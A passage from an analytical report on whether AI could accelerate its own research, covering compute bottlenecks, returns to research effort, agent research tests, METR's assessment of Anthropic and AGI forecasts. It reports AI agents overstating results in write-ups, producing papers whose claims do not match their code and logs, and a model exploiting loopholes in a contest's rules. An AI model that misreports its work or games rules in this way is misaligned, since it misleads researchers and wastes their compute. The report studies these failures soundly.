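Halving the size of ρ squares the ceiling. But when labour only doubles, output rises by about 40% in every row, so an economist studying firms that doubled their workforces could not easily tell a ceiling of 5.7 from no ceiling.

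Even a low ceiling would allow rapid progress until discoveries became harder to make. At 5.7 times the present pace, a year's progress would take about nine weeks, and at 32 times it would take 11 days. Economists hold compute fixed to see what software could achieve without new chips, but the ceiling rises in proportion to compute, because doubling both inputs doubles the output. OpenAI's compute has recently grown about fourfold a year.

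They also have to choose the weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 drops from 32 to 7.6.

### Why the bottleneck might be weak

Researchers at Epoch AI used this kind of formula to argue that scarce compute would cut an acceleration short. They knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they used an example from US manufacturing, where an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With complements that strong, they expected an acceleration driven by software alone to die out before AI became ten times as efficient. Tom Davidson quotes and answers their argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought published and labels a rough research note.

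Estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. Davidson gives several reasons to distrust these estimates for AI research. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands or millions. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show easier substitution, perhaps because firms need time to redesign production around a plentiful input. Fast AI workers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks, though that seems optimistic if finding out which reorganisation works requires long experiments.

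The economic estimates also describe only the effect of adding workers, while AI systems that do research could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but factory data include nothing comparable on the effect of more capable workers.

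Davidson relies most on a judgement about the ceiling. After talking to AI researchers about what unlimited expert labour could do, Davidson found a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Such a workforce could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small ones and optimise all the software, while a washing-machine factory offers far fewer such opportunities. Some routes to better AI might also need little experimental compute, and a lab could concentrate on whichever worked best. Davidson therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means compute would hardly slow the early stages of an acceleration but might well stop the later ones. Forethought's note acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

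Davidson's overall estimate is a 10–40% chance that, despite compute limits, software improvements will multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. Someone could think this unlikely and still expect AI research to speed up a great deal.

The most important objection is that when methods become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so neither input to research is really fixed. But this holds only if experiments can keep using models of the same ability. If a useful experiment must use 1% as much compute as the lab's largest training run, better methods make the largest model more capable, but the lab can still run only the same number of useful experiments.

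Davidson answers that the world can run fewer of these near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet progress has not slowed. However, the leading labs have taken a growing share of the world's chips. A lab whose research budget grew as fast as its training runs could have kept running as many near-frontier experiments as before.

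### Whether experiments must grow with frontier models

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the manufacturing estimates with data from AI labs. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and how the labs responded suggests how well compute and workers can replace each other. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab uses four times as much compute per employee when the elasticity of substitution is 2, and the same amount when it is zero.

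Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between compute and labour, which makes them strong substitutes. When they used the number of near-frontier experiments as the input instead of compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

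The same behaviour can produce both results. Suppose the price of an operation halves while a lab's largest training run becomes ten times larger, so that an experiment at 1% of the scale of the largest run costs five times as much. Suppose also that the lab spends a growing share of its research budget on compute. If compute is the input, the lab has spent a larger share on something that became cheaper, as firms do when it can replace other inputs. If near-frontier experiments are the input, the lab has spent a larger share on something that became more expensive, as firms do when they cannot manage without it.

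Whitfill and Wu find that with an elasticity above 1, a self-sustaining acceleration is possible if research pays off well enough. With an elasticity below 1, it would require each improvement to make further ones so much easier that even a fixed team of human researchers could start it, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

The data are weakest on the most disputed question. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how a lab divided its compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that every lab in every year spent a third as much on research compute as on training. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending, which suggests a very different split. The headcounts also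 mix researchers with other staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

The first version uses better data, but it also has a problem. If it were correctly specified, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, yet doing so changed the answer completely.

Evidence from outside the labs' accounts is also divided. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs to larger ones, and might learn to do it better. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains from the transformer design appeared only as models grew, so a lab confined to small experiments might have underrated it. How much small experiments can reveal probably depends on the kind of research. An engineer who speeds up existing code can test the change with little compute, while someone with a new way to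 train very large models may have to train a fairly large one.

### Returns to research effort

Even with enough compute, AI's speedup of its own research could slow down because improvements get harder to find. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, r. Doubling research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

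Suppose AI does all the research and AI's efficiency doubles. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles efficiency again, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the acceleration fades.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in published papers, their proxy for research effort. Their central estimates ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21). The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values below 1.

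Chan and colleagues calculate what the central estimates would imply if nothing else slowed progress. The first doubling would take 4.5 months, matching the recent pace of software progress, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before, so the second would take 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI would be progressing more than ten times as fast as today. The acceleration would eventually end, because r must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

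But the number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, an idea inspired by work in computer vision, and a count of language papers misses the effort behind it. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would show slower growth in effort and therefore higher returns. Chan and colleagues note that the estimated returns could instead be too high, because training compute grew rapidly throughout the period and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on it. Computer chess has better records, because ratings track the strength of programs year by year. A comparison in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the central estimate for chess at 0.83.

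Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using OpenAI's inputs. Since ChatGPT's release, the company's compute spending had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while language models' efficiency had improved about threefold a year. Giving compute about two-thirds of the weight, they got an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold.

All of these figures depend on the assumption that research input grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch, point out that it would grow more slowly if compute for experiments stayed fixed. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If ρ is 0 and there is no ceiling, only the remaining third of the input would grow, which cuts estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Giving compute and labour equal weights, as Davidson does, would still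 put the estimates between 0.6 and 0.95.

Scarce compute could therefore prevent a self-sustaining acceleration without setting a hard limit on the speed of progress. Davidson's point about experiments again provides an exception. If better methods reduce the compute needed for each experiment at the same rate as they reduce the compute needed to run each AI researcher, both inputs grow and r keeps its full value.

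### More AI researchers, or more capable ones

The usual calculations treat enough mediocre researchers as equal to one brilliant one. Tadepalli instead separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute can do on tasks that AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Both have to improve fast enough for AI to keep speeding up its own research. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but people still have to do the rest of the research. If only capability improves, the lab spreads the same limited supply of AI labour over more tasks.

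For each kind of improvement, Tadepalli calculates a return that has to exceed 1. The return on capability is 3.45. This figure relies on METR's measurements of time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. Tadepalli assumes that AI takes over tasks in order of length and estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The assumption is doubtful for research, where an expert might need only minutes to judge whether an experiment is worth running, but AI might still do it badly.

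The return on efficiency is only 1.07, because research staff have grown 2.4-fold a year, almost as fast as efficiency, which has improved about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that span the published estimates, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, and including those limits would lower the figure.

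### Limits on dividing the work

A lab with a million automated researchers and enough chips for all their experiments might still not know how to use them all at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with manufacturing. A second robot factory doubles robot output, but a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing. More researchers help only if the lab can give them different useful tasks and combine the results.

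Some steps also have to wait for others. Suppose an improvement takes 20 two-week experiments, each designed from the results of the one before. The project takes 40 weeks however many researchers work on it. Extra chips would let the lab run several such projects at once, but only faster chips or better methods would shorten each one. The standard growth models ignore this and allow progress to become arbitrarily fast if research effort is large enough. Ho and Whitfill note that no number of brilliant researchers could produce unlimited progress in five minutes.

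Trammell therefore adds a variable for the technology used to divide and coordinate research, such as software that manages teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it only keeps pace with ordinary progress, automation may raise the speed of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

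Automated researchers have some advantages over people in working together. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, without years of training, and copies can share code and experiment logs. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and a hundred copies with the same blind spot may be less useful than two researchers who disagree. Trammell expects automation to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together, but nobody has good estimates of how quickly that number would grow afterwards.

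### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers: the return to research, how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. If the product exceeds 1, each round of improvement produces a larger one, and the acceleration sustains itself. With this method, they don't have to model how people, AI and experiments combine.

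They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. The historical relationship implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so under this calculation Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

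Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

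The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people often overestimate how much AI helps them and staff time is only one input to research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has been growing. The latest gain may be well above that average, since a model that can finish a whole project adds more to research than one that completes lines of code. METR later found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which shows that AI is speeding up research. But Anthropic was also adding chips quickly, so the finding does not show that the speed-up would continue without new ones.

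The comparison of 9% with 15% is also uncertain, because the threshold depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, but the estimates they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in inputs, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold only about 7%, which AI would already have passed. With the 1.5-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found in small models, the threshold would be about 42%. The tenfold estimate is more recent, and research inputs may have grown faster in the period it covers, so 7% is probably too low, but uncertainty about the rate of efficiency improvement is still enough to reverse the conclusion.

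Two other loops could help AI speed up its own research. Methods that run AI with less compute would let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, which could keep research accelerating even if the main loop alone could not. Better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This second loop already operates, but it is slower because it depends on building chips and data centres.

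### How acceleration could stay narrow

AI may speed up only some parts of AI research. Suppose a training run has two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. The lab has nearly doubled its efficiency, but further work on the cheaper step can save at most another $0.5 million. Some improvements also have natural limits. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think progress will probably come in spurts for this reason, each ending when the parts that AI cannot yet improve hold back the rest.

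An acceleration could also continue for a long time without producing AGI. The loop depends only on the abilities that improve algorithms, such as programming and designing tests, and not on broader ones, such as managing a hospital or judging a legal dispute. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 76% as long as the last but adds only 70% as much to the broader abilities, progress in algorithms speeds up while progress in the broader abilities slows down.

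If AI progress speeds up in coding and mathematics but not in other fields, the most likely reason is that feedback in those other fields is slow. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would still affect the world, because cheap, excellent programming and mathematics are valuable and can be dangerous. It could also broaden if researchers found a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples.

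### Which numbers are guesses

Several of the most important numbers in these models come from rough proxies, and some are not based on any measurements. Labs hold most of the data that would improve these estimates.

| Number | What estimates rely on now | What would improve them |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Outside estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year | Training compute of models released since 2024, and tests at several scales |
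| Division of research spending | Partial figures for staff and experiments; almost none for running AI researchers | Yearly spending on each |
| Research gain from a more capable model | Surveys of staff | Randomised trials that compare models |
| How well labour replaces compute (ρ) | Manufacturing data and 27 observations of AI labs | Teams with randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute |
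| Whether experiments must grow with models | Assumptions in both directions | Tests of whether results from small runs hold in large ones |
| How many AI researchers can work together | No good estimate | Growing groups of agents on the same problem for a fixed time |

The first row may deserve the most attention. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. But that ranking applies only to a model without experimental compute. The fifth row matters more for the dispute between Davidson and Epoch, and only organisations that can afford very large training runs can test it fully.

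Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, as a cheaper way to learn about ρ. The answers would help to estimate how much weight each input deserves. They would be much less useful for estimating the ceiling, because doubling labour speeds up progress by 38% when ρ is −0.4 and by 41% when it is 0, a difference too small for managers to judge. An experiment with AI agents could increase labour a hundredfold, which would make progress about 4 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and about 10 times as fast if it is 0.

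## Tests and measurements of AI doing AI research

The economic models do not show how good AI is at AI research. To measure this, some researchers have given research problems to AI agents, systems that can write and run code by themselves, and judged the results. Others have studied how much AI speeds up work inside a frontier lab. In 2026, agents did badly on most tests of original research, but METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI.

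### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently devised. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%.

A similar test by the AI company Prime Intellect helps illustrate what such percentages mean. Agents start with a script that trains a small language model (124 million parameters) and try to reach a fixed level of performance in fewer training steps. The starting method needs 3,290 steps and the latest claimed record is 2,600, which is 690 fewer. An agent that achieved 15% of that gain would save about 100 steps, and one that achieved 2% would save about 14.

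Both models in Epoch's test also overstated their results in their write-ups. This could waste a lab's scarce compute, because researchers usually try a method in small runs before they pay for a large one. If an agent reports ten successes and only one is real, researchers have to repeat the small runs or risk nine failed large runs.

Epoch also tested two newer models, which did better but still did not fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that models had become better at inventing methods. This will keep happening, because published methods soon enter the next models' training data.

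The same models have done much better at other research tasks. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single chip. Claude Fable 5 did best, both at the task and at exploiting loopholes in its rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, from a fairly vague prompt. Labs have established recipes for post-training, so GPT-5.6 Sol could do this without inventing anything.

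### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The same kinds of failure appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the work with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and different software for running the agent. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but the judges' own work on these problems made them better placed than most peer reviewers to spot a bad answer.

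Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected a larger sample in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They had three agents do research in 13 areas of computer science, from finding an idea to writing the paper, with three attempts per agent in each area. The agents were Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, running models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They produced 117 papers for about $9 each.

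An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 it gave typical human submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference. But this reviewer was poor at telling good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers had scored accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones, while the gap in the automated reviewer's scores was only 0.25 points.

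When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, Claude Code's average score fell by 0.85 points. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. Zhang and colleagues checked the papers by hand and found that 31% of Claude Code's papers, 5% of Codex's and 77% of Kimi Code's described results or methods that did not match the code and logs. About half of the papers relied on experiments too limited to support a conclusion, such as tests on a single small dataset. Codex's papers were the most honest of the three agents' work, but they often avoided overclaiming by presenting the research as a pilot study.

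### What happened with faster chips

To see whether better hardware would help, Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on the eight topics that needed GPUs, using Nvidia's H100 instead of the slower A6000. Codex had a similar budget and three tries at each topic. Its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and they concluded that the bottleneck was Codex's ability to design experiments rather than compute.

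The fall could well be due to chance, because each group had only 24 papers. If their scores varied as much as Codex's manuscript scores did, a gap of 0.25 would be common even without a real difference. For the same reason, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of up to about half a point. The paper also gives the number of H100s as one in one place and eight in another, so it is unclear how much extra compute Codex had.

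Higher spending did not seem to help much either. FARS, an automated research system, reportedly cost about $1,040 per paper, more than 100 times as much as Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code. The manuscript-only reviewer gave FARS's papers an average score of 5.06, lower than Claude Code's. Because FARS is a different system, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of compute.

The conclusion about Codex is plausible, but it does not apply to a frontier lab. An agent that designs poor experiments gains little from running them faster. Anthropic and OpenAI employ people who are good at designing experiments, so they may have many more worthwhile experiments than their chips can run. Better agents could also design more worthwhile experiments than the available chips can run, and the same test might then show a large benefit from faster chips.

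The choice of topics also hides the effect of scarce compute, because an agent that picks a project to suit one chip will rarely need more. The agents had information about their hardware when they chose their ideas, and their instructions warned them against projects that needed more. Many of the academics in CSET's survey had adapted to limited compute in the same way.

Small tests also underrate methods that, like the transformer, save the most compute in large models. Epoch's budget of thousands of dollars was large for a test, but tiny compared with the billions that a frontier lab spends on research compute each year.

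### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

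Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes METR's list of what it could examine. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

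METR mainly relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered other evidence and judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

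Outsiders could see only part of this acceleration. Anthropic had put it at 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Three of those models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with internal data and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

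### Whether more compute caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It based this finding on Anthropic's training figures, and outsiders have little to check it against. Kaplan has said that most of the 2026 Claude models took little compute to train, which is at least consistent with the finding.

If METR is right, Anthropic's methods and data must have improved very fast. Anthropic's growth rates are not public, but suppose that its training compute had been growing fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined twelvefold. "Efficiency" here covers everything except training compute, including better data and practice environments for reinforcement learning. At the combined rate, two years of progress is a 144-fold gain. To achieve that in one year while training compute still grew only fourfold,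 efficiency would have to grow 36-fold. Even at METR's low figure of 1.3 years of progress in one year, efficiency would have to grow about sixfold.

But training compute is only one kind of compute. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, and part of that may have gone to running many more experiments and AI agents. METR's finding therefore does not show that Anthropic's research has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

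METR roughly estimated that 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, according to Infobae. If that means 80% of the added speed, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its old level. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the following 12 months. This is the most direct evidence available on whether a frontier lab is about to hit a bottleneck, but METR had little confidence in it because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. The finding also covers only one company and one year.

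### What METR could not publish or rule out

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that revealing what drove the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That concern is reasonable, but the removal means the public has to rely on METR's judgement. Even people who saw the evidence found it ambiguous, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team.

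METR listed several reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so Anthropic's models may have improved less at other work. Factors other than AI may have contributed more than METR allowed for. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration was a return to its usual pace.

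The estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and AI was taking over more research tasks. The index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world usefulness.

### Surveys and counts of code

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. In May 2026, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

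Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, Anthropic would not necessarily be progressing 12 times as fast. If experimental compute stayed fixed and had the same weight as labour, 12 times the labour would speed up research about 3.5-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and about 2.5-fold with an elasticity of 0.7. The gap between the polls and the index could therefore come from scarce compute, exaggerated answers or both.

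Counts of code can also overstate how much AI speeds up research, because AI may write more lines than a person to do the same job. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some colleagues at METR disagreed. Suppose code and all other work contribute equally to research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and the amount of other work stays the same. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If AI needs twice as many lines as a person for the same job, the useful amount of code is only four times as large, and output doubles.

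Randomised trials should settle such questions, but they have become hard to run. In METR's trials, developers choose tasks and are randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. In a February 2026 update, METR quoted a developer who avoided submitting tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 without it, for fear of having to do them by hand. If many developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most, the trials will underestimate its benefits.

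### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic also measures how much of its research Claude leads. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This measure does not show how fast the research goes or how much it contributes to better models. For example, making a minor adjustment to a training run is a very different achievement from developing a new way of training, even if Claude leads both.

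The measure also depends on what counts as leading. In June, according to The Decoder, Anthropic said that people made a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of work. Yet two months later, Claude led at most about a quarter of the research. Both statements could be true if most decisions in a project are small and Claude makes them, while a person still chooses the project and decides when to abandon it.

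Research led by Claude could explain only a small part of a doubling. If the 26% is a share of the work people would otherwise have done, and it now takes no human time while people do the remaining 74% at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead, which is also what Anthropic told METR.

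### Why the tests and the observations differ

The difference between AI assisting people and AI working alone may explain much of the conflict. Someone at Anthropic can choose a promising idea, have Claude write the code and notice when a result looks wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents were good at the engineering but not at the rest of the research, and a lab can use the engineering without relying on the agents' judgement. An experiment could test this explanation by giving the same problems to researchers alone, agents alone, and researchers with agents. If agents do poorly alone because they lack human direction, researchers with agents should do far better than agents alone.

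The tests also use different types of task. Anthropic's index measures how well its models do on tasks with checkable answers, and a company can raise such scores through many small improvements. Epoch asked for a new method, and Kirgis and colleagues asked for a new finding. Testers could measure engineering and invention separately by giving one group of agents a description of the human method and asking another group to find it unaided. If the first group usually succeeded and the second usually failed, the likely cause of the failures would be a shortage of ideas.

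The effect of scale is harder to test because few organisations can afford the compute. A lab could have its best agents and its best researchers work separately on the same problem, with compute budgets of $10,000, $1 million and $100 million. If people gained much more than agents from the larger budgets, poor judgement would be limiting the agents. If both gained a lot, compute would be limiting both. The rerun of Codex on faster chips covered only the cheapest part of such an experiment.

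Some of the conflict may come from biased measurement. If Anthropic's training concentrated on tasks like those in its index, scores would rise faster than general ability. Evaluators could check for this by using new tasks that are hard to score and having experts judge the work without knowing which model did it. The controlled tests tend to understate current ability because they often use older models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6, while METR's assessment included models that finished training as late as autumn 2026.

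METR may soon be able to investigate some of this from inside Anthropic. In October 2026 the company gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. If those details include the methods that have improved fastest, outsiders will still find it hard to judge how much of the progress came from AI.

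## How forecasts of AGI treat resource limits

After METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, several well-known forecasters brought forward their dates for AGI or similar systems, some by years. A shortage of compute, data or talent could make those dates too early. Some forecasts explicitly include such a shortage, while others omit it.

### Three kinds of forecast

The simplest forecasts extend a trend in AI ability. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when an AI has a 50% chance of completing it. The tasks are mostly in software. According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

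*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast of this kind, made when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. A new model soon reached about 12 hours, which made the guess look too low, but METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the match may be partly luck. This kind of forecast has no term for compute and assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue, including rapid growth in compute. A compute shortage would therefore affect the forecast only after the trend had slowed.

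Other forecasts estimate how much compute AGI would need and when a lab will have that much. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report did this in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that Cotra averaged several guesses about the compute required. Some were based on the computing power of a human brain. The highest, 10^45 FLOP, was based on all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. The largest model at the time, GPT-3, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train.

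Cotra then forecast that effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Between 2020 and 2025 it grew 10.7-fold a year, because training compute grew 3.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold. If AGI needed a trillion times GPT-3's effective compute, reaching that level would take 22 years at the forecast rate and less than 12 at the 2020–2025 rate. If a shortage stopped training compute from growing while efficiency still tripled every year, it would take 25 years.

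Cotra's median date was in the 2050s, which now looks much too late. The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to improve by 30% a year but which actually improved by 200%. The 30% estimate came mainly from a study of image recognition, and Cotra had written that this part of the model received the least research. A later recalculation used measured growth rates in a model derived from Cotra's and gave 2030.

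The third kind of forecast simulates AI research, with compute and labour as inputs. One such model comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the model sets an amount of effective compute at which AI becomes an "Automated Coder", meaning that a lab would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The original version derived this amount from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon would be long enough for an Automated Coder, or whether any would. Lifland and colleagues therefore added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on the labs' revenue.

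In a simulation, a chip shortage slows progress by making training runs smaller and leaving fewer chips for experiments to improve methods. AI labour can make up for some of the shortage, so the result depends on how easily labour can replace compute (the elasticity of substitution), which has been poorly measured.

### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, added compute to the time-horizon trend. They start from the assumption that the horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute:

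Y = F(A × C)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute, and F can be almost any smooth function. Their next assumption is about how fast methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises. E is experimental compute, λ determines how much additional experiments help, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments, rather than labour, limits research.

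Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles where the numerator and denominator grow equally fast. If A grew faster than this, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas would outpace the increase in experiments, and A's growth would slow. The steady growth rate of A is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of E.

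Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, g. Effective compute then grows at (1 + λ/β) × g. Because time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they infer that each 1% of extra effective compute lengthens the horizon by a constant percentage, γ. This gives:

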